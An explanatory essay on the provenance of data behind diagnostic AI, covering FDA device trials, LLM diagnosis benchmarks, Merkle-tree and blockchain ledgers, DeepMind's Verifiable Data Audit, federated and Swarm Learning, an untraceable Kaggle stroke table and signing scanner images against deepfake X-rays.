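Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of the trials had a main measure that directly concerned patients' health or daily lives, such as survival or serious illness. Most of the rest measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. The researchers found the trials through links in FDA's public summaries, so they probably missed some, but only hundreds of missed trials would change the result much.

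Public information about the tests is also limited. For 691 devices that FDA had cleared by 2023, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that sample size was reported for 323, study sites for 127 and patients' demographic characteristics for 31. For the other 660, a hospital could not tell from the public information whether the test included patients like its own.

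External validation is also rare in some areas of published research. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Seventeen tested a model on patients from another place or institution, and four used an independent outside group. The reviewers did not count repeated tests on the same public dataset as independent confirmation. Readers need to know where each study's data came from to make that distinction, which matters because ten good scores on one dataset are much weaker evidence than ten from different hospitals.

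Hospitals should not accept provenance records in place of missing trials. If a tool has no trial, somebody should run one, because even a complete history of the training data would not show whether patients benefit. But for many tools, the best evidence hospitals have today is a test that the maker ran on stored images, and in these cases they most need to know where both the training and the test data came from.

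### What drug regulation does and does not support

New drugs in the United States need clinical trials that show they are safe and effective. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that most AI devices reach the market by a route that requires only "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device. Drug makers must also keep a record of every batch they produce, even after trials have shown that the drug works.

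The blood thinner heparin is an example of why doctors need both evidence that a product works and a guarantee of its provenance. They had used heparin for decades when, in early 2008, American patients began to have severe and sometimes fatal reactions. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had added a cheap substance that the standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. The earlier evidence about heparin was still sound, but it didn't apply to what was in those vials. The manufacturer, Baxter, first recalled particular batches and later nearly all of its heparin.

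Two copies of a finished model are identical, whereas two batches of a drug can differ. A hospital can use a hash to check that its copy is the version from the trial, without knowing anything about the training images. An update is more like a new batch, and a large one may be more like a new drug. The X-rays given to the model, however, vary every day. The comparison with drugs is therefore a reason to keep a reliable record of model versions and clinical inputs. It also gives some reason to record training data, since a developer who learns that a supplier's images were fake will want to know which models were trained on them.

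Drug trials also depend on provenance. Regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works, but they need to know that the patients in the trial existed. FDA inspectors can compare a trial's results with the original records.

### Good diagnoses from untraceable training data

General-purpose language models are the hardest case for anyone who insists on provenance for training data, because some diagnose very well even though no hospital could trace each item in their training text.

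In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on cases that included real emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three stages, from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At triage, it gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 cases, against 55% for physicians. The model worked only from text, so the study did not test its ability to read an X-ray.

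Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science* on 22 October and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, and the other two watch costs and check the panel's work. MAI-DxO can run on models from several companies.

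*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and breathing failure, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. One language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case but reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. Another, the Judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and scores it on a five-point scale. A four or five counts as correct, because the answer would lead to largely the same treatment.

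MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

This comparison is fairer than the one in the 2025 version because the doctors could use references. There, 21 generalist physicians had to work without search engines or other outside help and scored 20%, about a quarter of MAI-DxO's score. Doctors with references did much better, but MAI-DxO still got more than twice as many cases right. Its lead might be smaller over teams of specialists, who would see many of these patients in practice, but the study did not include such teams.

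None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint that would have gone away on its own, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease in a healthy person. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, so the 80% is more reassuring than the 83%. But a simulated patient doesn't get worse while waiting for a scan or bleed after a biopsy. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, but there is no evidence yet about whether using it would improve anyone's health.

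A high score for final diagnoses can also hide weaknesses earlier in the process. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a study of 21 general-purpose models and 29 standard cases. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at differential diagnosis, the step of listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

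Nori and colleagues lacked provenance for the language models' training data. The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but the models might still have seen some of them in training and remembered the answers. The researchers couldn't search the training data to check, so they held back the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the 248 older cases, which is good evidence that it was not just remembering answers.

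For this purpose, the date a case was published and the date the model's training data ended largely replaced a record of billions of documents. Anyone can check the publication date with the journal, but the training date comes from the company that made the model, so outsiders still have to trust the company. A provenance guarantee for this one date would be much easier to provide than one for the whole training set, and it might be nearly as useful to a buyer.

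The simulation also mixed real and invented medical data. When a player ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result without marking it as synthetic. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. Inventing results was sensible in the simulation, because players would have learned from "not available" that they were on the wrong track. But a developer who later trained a model on these consultations would need to know which results came from a real patient.

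### Test data, clinical data and training data

A provenance guarantee is most needed for test data. If a model passes a good test, a hospital can overlook the unknown origin of its training data, but it has no similar way to make up for a test of unknown origin. The developer usually knows which cases the model got wrong and has a motive to drop them or change their labels under the guise of correcting them. A guarantee would also take less work for test data, because test sets are usually much smaller than training sets. The median sample size was 300 among the FDA-cleared devices that reported one.

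For clinical inputs, the need for a provenance guarantee arises after something has gone wrong. Suppose a tool analyzes a man's chest X-ray, his doctor sends him home, and a year later he has advanced lung cancer. An investigator runs the tool again on the archived image, and it flags a nodule. The vendor may have updated the model since the first analysis. The hospital's software may have shrunk the image before sending it to the tool. Or the tool may have flagged the nodule the first time and the doctor ignored it.

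The man's family, the doctor, the hospital and the vendor would each prefer a different explanation, and the hospital and vendor keep the logs. An entry made on the day, with the hash of the image, the model version and the tool's answer, would show which explanation is right, provided none of the parties could alter it later. A trial could not replace that entry, because even a finding that the tool detects 95% of cancers would not establish what happened to this man.

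Such entries matter even more for language models, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Running MAI-DxO again might produce a different series of questions and tests, so an investigator would need a record of the original series.

The need for a guarantee is real but weaker for training data, because a trial on new patients can show that a model works whatever data it was trained on. A record is still useful for ruling out overlap with test data, judging which patients the model may fail, and recalling models after someone discovers bad data. A truthful description of the data is often enough to judge which patients the model may fail. For example, a hospital that treats children can see from the age distribution that a model was trained only on adults, without needing a signature on every image.

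### Settling for less than a full guarantee

The four premises support a guarantee for some data and some users, and a developer could reasonably do less elsewhere. For training data, publishing good documentation may be enough, because most of the trouble with the Kaggle tables came from missing descriptions. Documentation alone is less adequate for test results and clinical logs, where the person writing it may have the most to hide.

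Another view is that a guarantee is useful only where contributors distrust one another. If five competing hospitals pool their X-rays to train a model, each may worry that another will supply poor images and later deny it. A record that none of them can rewrite would protect them all. A single hospital that trains a model on its own images for its own doctors gains much less, since it would mostly be proving to itself where the images came from. It might still want a guarantee for its clinical log, because its patients have no control over the hospital's records.

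Hashing the images takes little computing time. A million X-rays of ten megabytes each come to ten terabytes, and a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second would finish in under six hours. Finding out what to record is the expensive part. If the images came from 200 hospitals, and it took a week of staff time per hospital to establish which scanners, patients and labelling rules were involved, the work would take one person about four years. The developer could spend the same money on a larger trial, which would be the better choice for many tools.

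Complete provenance may be impossible to establish for old datasets, however much is spent. The radiologists who marked the lung scans in LIDC-IDRI are anonymous, and a hash made today can only reveal changes made to the files from now on. A rule requiring complete provenance for all training data would exclude such collections, including some with many years of follow-up that nobody can quickly replace. A more sensible rule would let developers train on them, with the gaps clearly marked, and require better records for the data used to test the finished tool.

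A strict rule could also do harm by excluding poorer hospitals. A clinic with an old scanner, paper records and no one to manage its signing keys might not be able to meet the standard. If developers left its patients out, the model might work worse for people like them, even if every image in the training set had an excellent record. Testing already does little to protect these patients. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 23 took place only in the United States, and companies often use FDA clearance to sell their tools in poorer countries without testing them there. A developer could accept the clinic's images with a plain description of their origin, then pay for a properly recorded test there before selling the clinic the tool.

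## How a ledger would record the data behind a diagnostic model

Most proposals for a medical ledger leave medical data, such as X-rays, in the hospital's own storage. The ledger receives only hashes, signatures and short descriptions.

Storing hashes in the ledger instead of the X-rays themselves protects patients' privacy and saves space. The hashes of a million X-rays take up 32 megabytes, but the usual design stores only one 32-byte hash for the whole collection.

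### From a million hashes to one

The hospital's computer first calculates the SHA-256 hash of every file. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, and carries on until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. With eight X-rays it looks like this:

```
                    top value
            H1234               H5678
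        H12       H34       H56       H78
       H1  H2    H3  H4    H5  H6    H7  H8
```

H3 is the hash of the third X-ray, and H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together. Lightening one pixel of the third X-ray changes H3, H34, H1234 and the top value.

A researcher who has a copy of the third X-ray may want to confirm that it was in the collection. The hospital sends the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The researcher hashes the X-ray to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result equals the top value in the ledger, the X-ray was in the collection. The researcher doesn't need to see any of the other seven X-rays to confirm this.

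Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof. Starting from one X-ray, twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so a million X-rays need a proof of about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up about 640 bytes, the length of a short email.

The hospital signs the top value with its private key and enters it in the ledger with the date and the number of files. Removing even one X-ray later would produce a different top value.

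It takes more work to prove that an X-ray was *not* in a training set, which a developer needs to know before using it to test the model. If the hospital sorts the hashes before building the tree, and somebody checks the order, it can prove that a hash is missing by showing the two adjacent hashes it would fall between. This rules out only an exact copy, because the same X-ray saved as a JPG has a different hash. The check could therefore miss many of the duplicates in pooled medical datasets.

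### What later entries record

The top value fixes which files were in the collection. Later entries connect it to what people did with them. Proposals differ in the details, but a fairly complete set would look like this:

| Event | In the ledger | Outside the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dataset | Signed top value, number of files, date | Images, full list of hashes |
| Consent | Hash of the permission, any later withdrawal | Consent form, patient's name |
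| Labelling | Top value of the label files, who or what made them | Labels, instructions to annotators |
| Training run | Top values of the datasets used, hashes of code and settings | Code, settings, detailed logs |
| New model version | Hash of the model file, link to its training run | The model |
| Use on a patient | Hash of the image, model version, hash of the answer, time | Image, answer, medical record |

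An investigator could start with the answer a tool gave about one woman's X-ray and follow the links back to the model version, the training run and the training images. The investigator could also follow the links forward from a bad batch of images to every model version trained on it.

The ledger relies on people entering accurate information, and an entry that names a dataset doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. When a patient withdraws consent, the ledger adds a new entry and keeps the old one, which can conflict with laws that require data to be erased.

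### How several hospitals agree on an entry

A hospital that keeps the only copy of a ledger can still replace the whole ledger. A blockchain makes this harder because every member has a copy and the members have to agree on each new block. A block is a batch of entries that also contains the hash of the previous block. In Bitcoin, where anyone can take part, computers compete to solve a puzzle for the right to add the next block, and this uses a lot of electricity. Hospitals that know one another can instead use a *permissioned* blockchain, where only admitted members can write and they agree on new blocks by voting.

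*Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care*, a 2026 tutorial by Shahsavari, Baseri and colleagues, describes several voting methods. In the best known, practical Byzantine fault tolerance, one hospital proposes a block. The others check the signatures in it, tell one another which block they received, and accept it once enough of them report the same one. They need to compare blocks because a dishonest proposer might send different ones to different hospitals.

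The method works as long as fewer than a third of the members are faulty or dishonest. Four hospitals can therefore tolerate one such member, and seven can tolerate two. Three can't tolerate any, because if two of them give conflicting accounts of an entry, the third may be unable to tell which account is true.

The tutorial's own worked example overlooks this. In it, three hospitals train a model to outline brain tumours, and when one loses its network connection, the other two carry on. That deals with an outage, but a group of three has no protection against a dishonest member. (The example also requires at least 0.67 of the hospitals to take part, and two out of three is slightly less than that.)

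Members also need to be independent of one another. Four hospitals that belong to the same company could agree to rewrite the record, however many copies they held.

Voting requires many more messages as the group grows, because every hospital has to message every other. Four hospitals exchange 12 messages in a round of voting, and 50 exchange 2,450.

A *smart contract* is a program stored on the blockchain that every member runs on the same entries, so that all of them reach the same result. The hospitals could write one that rejects any training run whose dataset lacks a current consent entry, or any new model version that fewer than two hospitals have signed. This replaces an administrator who might make exceptions. A smart contract can keep a training run off the ledger, but it can't stop a developer from training the model anyway on a computer that doesn't check the ledger.

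### The Royal Free dispute

One of the best-known plans for a medical ledger used no voting. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, proposed it during a dispute about patient data.

In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several public hospitals, approached DeepMind about building software with the trust's data. According to *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), Google and the trust signed an eight-page agreement in September, and in November identifiable records on millions of patients began to flow to servers that processed them for DeepMind. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010 and five years of blood tests. Nobody told the patients or asked for their explicit consent.

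In February 2016, DeepMind announced that it was building Streams, a phone app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage that often has no early symptoms. The app ran a standard NHS formula on blood test results and did not use AI. DeepMind didn't mention how much data it had received, and the public found out in April from a *New Scientist* investigation.

Under British rules, a hospital doesn't need explicit consent to share a patient's records with someone helping to care for them. The trust and DeepMind relied on this rule for everyone whose records were shared. But by the trust's figure, kidney injury affects little more than one in six inpatients, and the records included people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the hospital years earlier or had died. The agreement also allowed DeepMind to build diagnostic tools for a wide range of diseases. DeepMind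 said it was working only on kidney injury. Powles and Hodson replied that the public couldn't know what DeepMind was doing, because no independent party had examined its systems.

### Verifiable Data Audit

On 9 March 2017, a week before that article came out, DeepMind announced a plan to let outsiders check its use of patient data. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) described a ledger that would add an entry each time DeepMind's systems used a piece of patient data. Each entry would include the reason, such as checking a blood test against the NHS formula for kidney injury. Hospital staff would be able to search the ledger as entries were added and set alarms for unusual activity. In time, patients or patient groups might also be able to look at it.

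DeepMind planned to store the entries in a growing Merkle tree, using an open-source program called Trillian. A hospital that saved the tree's top value on Monday could ask on Friday for a short proof that the tree still contained all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suleyman and Laurie saw no need for a blockchain's voting or puzzles, because the health service already has institutions that people trust to do the checking. This is sensible, but somebody outside DeepMind has to save the top values, because otherwise DeepMind could rebuild the tree without anyone noticing.

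Suleyman and Laurie named three technical challenges, the first of which they called "no blind spots". If a program secretly copied the database without writing an entry, the ledger would show no sign of it. To rule this out, they proposed mathematical proofs about the software, expert audits of the code and the data centre, and research into trustworthy hardware. None of these is part of a ledger, and together they would probably cost much more than one.

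Different readers also need different views. Hospital staff might want every entry, while a patient might prefer a summary or an adviser who reads the log for them. A patient group might want to know whether DeepMind had run a learning algorithm on a dataset, but it would have no right to see whose records were in it.

The third problem was that patients' data move between hospitals, laboratories and devices, each with its own log or none. DeepMind's ledger would cover only what happened to the data on DeepMind's systems. Suleyman and Laurie suggested extending FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records, so that data could be tracked from one system to the next while each institution kept its own log.

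### What became of the plan

DeepMind hoped to have the first pieces of Verifiable Data Audit working by the end of 2017. In July of that year, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, concluded that the Royal Free trust had lacked a legal basis for using the records to test Streams. DeepMind responded in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017). The company admitted that it had misjudged the rules on patient data and should have told the public sooner, and it mentioned the audit system as something for the future.

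A year later the plan was still unfinished. DeepMind had appointed a panel of outside reviewers and told them it was "developing the foundations" for the system (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018).

The design firm IF worked on how the log might look to patients and auditors. IF's *Human-centred transparency for healthcare data* describes paper and screen prototypes, all with fictional data. People found the whole log overwhelming, so the designers showed a little at first and more on request. The part of IF's work that reached hospitals was a device that read doctors' NHS identity cards before they could log in to Streams.

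Google took over DeepMind's health team in 2019 and announced in 2021 that it would retire Streams. DeepMind does not appear to have published evidence that the audit ledger ever ran on hospital data.

Even a finished ledger would have settled only part of the dispute. It could have supported DeepMind's statement that it used the records only for kidney alerts, or shown it to be false. But the main complaint was that the trust had handed over records it had no right to share. A ledger would have recorded that transfer accurately, along with a reason both organisations considered valid at the time.

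### Training a model across several hospitals

The Royal Free's records went to one company, but in *federated learning*, which Google introduced in 2016, patient data stay at each hospital. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' data and returns only the changed parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The server averages the hospitals' parameters and sends out the new model for another round.

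The averaging usually gives more weight to hospitals with more data. If hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 X-rays return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same parameter, the new value is 0.44. The server does this for millions of parameters in every round.

Sending parameters instead of images protects patients' privacy better than pooling the images, although an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the parameters. It also makes provenance harder to establish, because the developer never sees the X-rays. A hospital could send parameters from poor, duplicated or deliberately poisoned images, and the person running the server would have only a list of numbers to judge the images by.

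*Securing Federated Learning With Blockchain in the Medical Field*, a 2026 review by Wang, Xie and colleagues, describes three ways of adding a blockchain to federated learning. The tutorial by Shahsavari and colleagues covers the same three and estimates their costs. In the *fully coupled* design, the hospitals run the blockchain themselves, put every update on it and merge the updates without a central server. In the *semicoupled* design (Wang and colleagues call it "flexibly coupled"), separate computers run the blockchain, check the updates and merge them. In the *loosely coupled* design, an ordinary server merges the updates, and the blockchain stores receipts and a reliability score for each hospital.

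The tutorial's estimates assume 50 hospitals and an 80-megabyte model, compressed to a tenth of its size for sending. The totals in the third row are based on the tutorial's figure of 200 rounds.

| | Fully coupled | Semicoupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who merges the updates | The hospitals | The blockchain's computers | A separate server |
| Added to the ledger per round | 400 MB | 10 to 100 kB | 15 to 50 kB |
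| Added over 200 rounds | 80 GB | 2 to 20 MB | 3 to 10 MB |
| Extra computing | 12–15% | 5–8% | 2–4% |
| Suggested number of participants | Up to 50 | Up to 100 | 200 or more |

Shahsavari and colleagues describe these as order-of-magnitude estimates. They rate the fully coupled design as the slowest per round, but later cite a comparison in which it was 30% to 40% faster. The gap in storage is easier to believe, because it follows from putting whole updates on the blockchain instead of their hashes. The fully coupled design is hard to justify when every member has to store 80 gigabytes for one small model.

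Waiting for the blockchain adds relatively little time to training across hospitals, which can take days. If the members take between one and ten seconds to agree on a block, the wait adds between three and 33 minutes over 200 rounds.

### What the blockchain adds to federated learning

The blockchain can replace the central server, so that training continues if one computer fails and no single organisation controls the merging. Control is the stronger reason to use it, because a backup server would be a much simpler way to deal with failures. A server's owner could quietly leave out a rival hospital's updates, and a shared record would make this easier to discover.

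The blockchain can also reject bad updates, for example by having a committee of members compare the updates and remove those that look very different from the rest. According to Shahsavari and colleagues, such methods keep a model usable with up to 30% of participants compromised, but reduce its accuracy by 3% to 5%. The protection comes from the comparison, however, which an ordinary server can also run.

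A ledger's main contribution is the record itself. In the semicoupled system the tutorial proposes, an entry contains a pseudonym for the hospital, the signed hash of its update, the round number and time, a link to proof of consent, and the result of an automatic check against the rules. An auditor could confirm that a particular hospital sent a particular update in round 12.

The list doesn't include a hash of the images. A hospital could train on different X-rays in every round, or drop the difficult ones halfway through, and its entries would look the same. Adding the top value of each hospital's Merkle tree would take 32 bytes per hospital and would at least commit the hospital to a fixed set of files. Without that value, the ledger records the history of the model's parameters much better than the history of the data.

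### Swarm Learning

The most prominent medical system of this kind is Swarm Learning, which Stefanie Warnat-Herresthal, Joachim Schultze and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. Some of them worked for Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which developed the software and later sold it.

A hospital joins a Swarm Learning network by registering through a smart contract on a permissioned blockchain. It trains the model on its own data and then shares its parameters with the other members. The members use the blockchain to choose a leader to merge the parameters, and the leader can change each round. Patient data and parameters stay off the blockchain.

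The researchers trained models for leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19 on more than 16,400 blood samples from 127 studies, each measured to show which genes were active. They also used more than 95,000 chest X-rays from a public NIH collection to detect several lung conditions. They divided the data among computers that stood in for hospitals, often unevenly, so that one might have many patients with a disease and another very few. The shared models generally did better than models trained at a single site.

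This was good evidence in 2021 that hospitals could gain from training together without pooling their records. The gain came from learning from more patients. The blockchain let the hospitals merge their parameters without a permanent central server, but such a server would have produced the same model if it had merged the same parameters in the same way. The accuracy figures therefore can't show whether the blockchain would have detected a hospital that changed its data or denied sending an update.

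The ledger didn't improve the data either. The software-made labels on the NIH X-rays were no more accurate after Swarm Learning than before.

Later studies also leave it unclear how much the ledger contributed to their results. Wang and colleagues cite a system that combined federated learning and a blockchain to detect lung cancer with 99.69% accuracy, and another that raised a standard measure of overlap between predicted and actual brain tumours by 1.99%. The second system gave more weight to better updates when merging them, which probably explains the improvement better than the ledger does. To isolate the ledger's effect, researchers would have to run the same training with and without it, have one participant cheat, and compare how often the others detected it.

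### A ledger for everyday use of a diagnostic tool

*Blockchain-Enabled Trust and Compliance for Clinical AI* (2026) comes closer to testing the ledger itself. It covers the later stage, when doctors use a finished model, and takes photographs of skin lesions as its example.

Before the model reads a photograph, the system checks who is asking, for what purpose, and whether the patient's consent still applies. If any check fails, the system blocks the request and records the refusal. Otherwise the model runs, and the system writes a *manifest*, a file with hashes of the photograph and the model's answer and details of the model version and settings. The manifest stays outside the ledger, which holds only the manifest's hash. Years later, an investigator could retrieve the manifest, check it against the hash in the ledger and repeat the analysis.

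The researchers ran nine simulated scenarios with 50 to 1,000 patients and about 43,000 uses of the model in total. They used no real photographs because they were testing the record-keeping, not the diagnosis. In the most demanding scenarios, patients had up to a 30% chance of withdrawing consent, and the system never ran the model after a withdrawal. The researchers also altered 50 of 200 manifests, and the system identified all 50 without a false alarm.

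The record-keeping added 1.25 milliseconds per request with 50 patients and 42.9 milliseconds with 1,000. People waiting for a diagnosis would not notice either delay. The trend is more concerning, because the system's capacity fell from 798 requests a second to 23 as the number of patients grew, although few hospitals would need even 23.

Despite its title, the study did not use a blockchain. The ledger was a single file on one computer, with each entry linked to the previous one by a hash, and only one program could write to it. It had no other members, voting or smart contracts. The paper acknowledges this and explains that the aim was to test the record-keeping separately.

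However, this choice weakens the study's tampering tests. The tests changed entries in the ledger without recalculating the hashes that followed, so the mismatch was certain to show. An insider with control of the file would recalculate them, and the altered ledger would then pass. The study had no copies held by other hospitals, which are supposed to prevent this.

The claim that the system is "production-ready" deserves similar caution. It is based on a score the researchers designed, which gives a weight of 35% each to blocking unauthorised users and respecting consent, and 15% each to speed and the audit record. The system averaged 0.93, above the 0.90 threshold for production-ready. A system whose ledger fails its integrity check can still score up to 0.85, which the researchers class as "acceptable". A failed check would rule the system out for a hospital that wants to use the ledger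 as evidence in a dispute.

### How many systems have reached patients?

Wang and colleagues kept 111 publications from 2,547 search results and examined 23 studies of blockchain with federated learning in more detail. None of the 23 was in clinical use. Ten were simulations, nine used existing patient data, three were only concepts, and one was an experiment under controlled conditions.

Many of the tests on existing data relied on small public datasets that researchers have used for years, such as one on diabetes among the Pima people of Arizona. Such tests can show that the software runs, but they provide little evidence about whether five hospitals with different scanners, lawyers and IT departments could operate it together.

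Shahsavari and colleagues sound more optimistic. They list five "representative deployments" in health care and conclude that such systems come within 2% to 3% of the accuracy of ordinary centralised training. The examples are much weaker than the heading suggests:

- A brain tumour project across 71 sites was real, but a footnote explains that it is primarily a federated learning platform. The blockchain features in the other examples.
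- A system for hospital records, listed as "multi-institutional", was evaluated only on CIFAR-10, whose pictures show things such as cats and lorries.
- A system for monitoring 50 patients cites two studies, and the tutorial says elsewhere that one of them was validated only through simulations.
- A COVID-19 system reached 94.2% accuracy on CT scans, against 95.1% for centralised training, with no mention of doctors using it.
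- MELLODDY, in which ten drug companies trained models together on data about 21 million chemical compounds, did use a ledger to keep track of the work. It was for discovering drugs and had no patients to diagnose.

None of these systems, therefore, has documented use in diagnosing patients. The same is true of Swarm Learning, Verifiable Data Audit and the system for skin photographs. A hospital may be running a diagnostic ledger without having published anything about it, but then there is no evidence of how well it works.

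According to other publications cited in the tutorial, automated provenance cuts the manual work of an audit by 70% to 80% and shortens the time needed to gather evidence for the FDA from between six and nine months to two or three. Such savings would be a good reason to buy a ledger, but no diagnostic system that uses one is in documented clinical use. A hospital should therefore treat the figures as claims and ask the seller which hospital achieved these savings and whether a well-kept ordinary database would have saved as much.

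MELLODDY is still the most instructive of the five because its members were competitors who wanted a better model without showing one another their compounds. Hospitals that already trust a university or a national health body to run the server need a shared ledger less.

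## Whether the entries in a ledger are true and complete

A ledger protects an entry only from the moment somebody writes it. If a hospital enters the hash of a faked X-ray, every later check will confirm that the fake is unchanged. A blockchain with 50 voting members has this problem as much as a single file of linked hashes does, because the members compare signatures and hashes but don't examine the patient.

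Allen and colleagues write that a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". They were discussing a popular proposal to use blockchains to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. A blockchain can't classify a picture, so another program has to do it first, and if that program is wrong, the blockchain preserves the error permanently. The same would happen with wrong medical labels, such as those in CheXpert that radiologists later rejected.

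Naserameri and Rilling (2026), in *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution*, conclude that blockchain enhances trust partly by ensuring "data immutability". Their review is about tools for programmers, and they acknowledge that real-world testing is limited. Immutability is a good reason to believe that an entry is the original one, but it is a reason to believe what the entry states only if somebody checked the statement before it was recorded.

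### If somebody had hashed the stroke table

The web page *Stroke Data* reproduces the Kaggle description of a stroke table, very probably the one that Gibson and colleagues could not trace. The description lists columns such as smoking status, type of work and whether the patient had ever married, and gives the origin as "(Confidential Source)".

If Kaggle had run a ledger and the uploader had entered the table's hash along with this description, the entry would have proved that the file existed by then and that the holder of a particular key had submitted it. Anyone with a copy, including every research team that built a model on the table, could have checked the hash years later and confirmed that the file was the same and that the description had read "Confidential Source" from the first day. But the entry would have been no evidence that the patients existed.

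The entry would still have had some uses. If articles based on the table had included its hash, anyone could have found them with a simple search. The entry could also outlast the file and preserve the reason for its removal. According to QUT, the researchers want Kaggle to remove both the stroke and diabetes tables. Kaggle's page for the deleted celebrity photographs doesn't include the reason they were removed.

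But a hash identifies only exact copies. Elzeki (2026), in *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, merged three Kaggle datasets, one of them on stroke, into 143,960 patient records. The merged file has a new hash that reveals nothing about the three originals, so a ledger would connect them only if somebody entered the link. (The description does name Kaggle as the source. It also calls the merged table the "Gold layer", which is data engineers' jargon for the last stage of processing, though a hurried reader might take it for a mark of quality.)

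A ledger entry might even have made things worse. Later researchers treated the stroke table's popularity as evidence of its quality, and some of them could have treated a blockchain record the same way.

If Kaggle had required a signed statement of origin for every medical table it published, it would not have accepted "Confidential Source" as an answer. The statement would have given the hospital's name, the dates of collection, how staff chose the patients and who approved the release. Someone at the hospital would have signed it together with the file's hash.

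An uploader whose data came from no hospital would have had to give up, admit that the origin was unknown or invented, or forge the statement. Admitting it is easy enough. The description of the *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, a set of 50,000 records on another site, states that its makers generated the data with GPT-4o. A forger would have had to name a real hospital, which could deny the claim, and would have left a dated false statement. A genuine statement would also have contradicted the articles that credited the uploader's table to Bangladeshi clinics or a consulting firm.

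Nearly all of this benefit comes from requiring the statement. Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and repositories make provenance reporting mandatory, and Kaggle could do so with a web form and an ordinary database. A ledger would add one useful protection by preventing the uploader or Kaggle from quietly rewriting the statement after a journal started asking questions.

Dominy describes a possible scheme that puts the steps in a sensible order. Medical experts collect the data, an independent service validates them, and an accredited registry then stores them, protected by a blockchain. Researchers need a certificate before a journal will consider their paper. The data-governance researcher Felix Ritchie, who wants a register of this kind, summed up the rule as "Unless you use a validated data set, you're not getting published, mate." The validation service would do the difficult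 and expensive part of the work before the blockchain was used.

### False entries and signing at the scanner

Somebody could alter an X-ray after the scanner makes it but before the hospital enters its hash in the ledger. Most of this gap closes if the scanner signs each image with a private key as it creates it, and the ledger accepts a hash only with a valid scanner signature.

*CT-GAN* recommended scanner signatures as the best way to detect the tumours that Mirsky's team had added and erased. Some suppliers of hospital image archives already offered the feature, but the researchers had never seen an archive use it. Habit may have been part of the reason. One supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told the team that hospitals sent images across their networks unencrypted because encryption was "not common practice".

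Seven years later, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports on a study in *Radiology* that again recommends signatures, which would be linked to the technologist and attached at the moment of capture. The study also recommends invisible watermarks, which tampering would damage. Mirsky's team had considered watermarks too, but warned that they add noise to an image and might interfere with diagnosis.

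The *Radiology* study also tested whether radiologists could spot fakes by eye. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. When they did not know the purpose of the study, only 41% noticed the images that ChatGPT had made. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%.

At 75% accuracy, most of the X-rays a radiologist flags as fake would be genuine, because fakes are presumably rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays are fake, and a radiologist correctly classifies 75% of the fakes and 75% of the genuine images. The radiologist will flag 75 fakes and 2,475 genuine X-rays, so only about 3% of the flags will be correct. If every scanner signed its images, a computer could find all 100 unsigned fakes in seconds.

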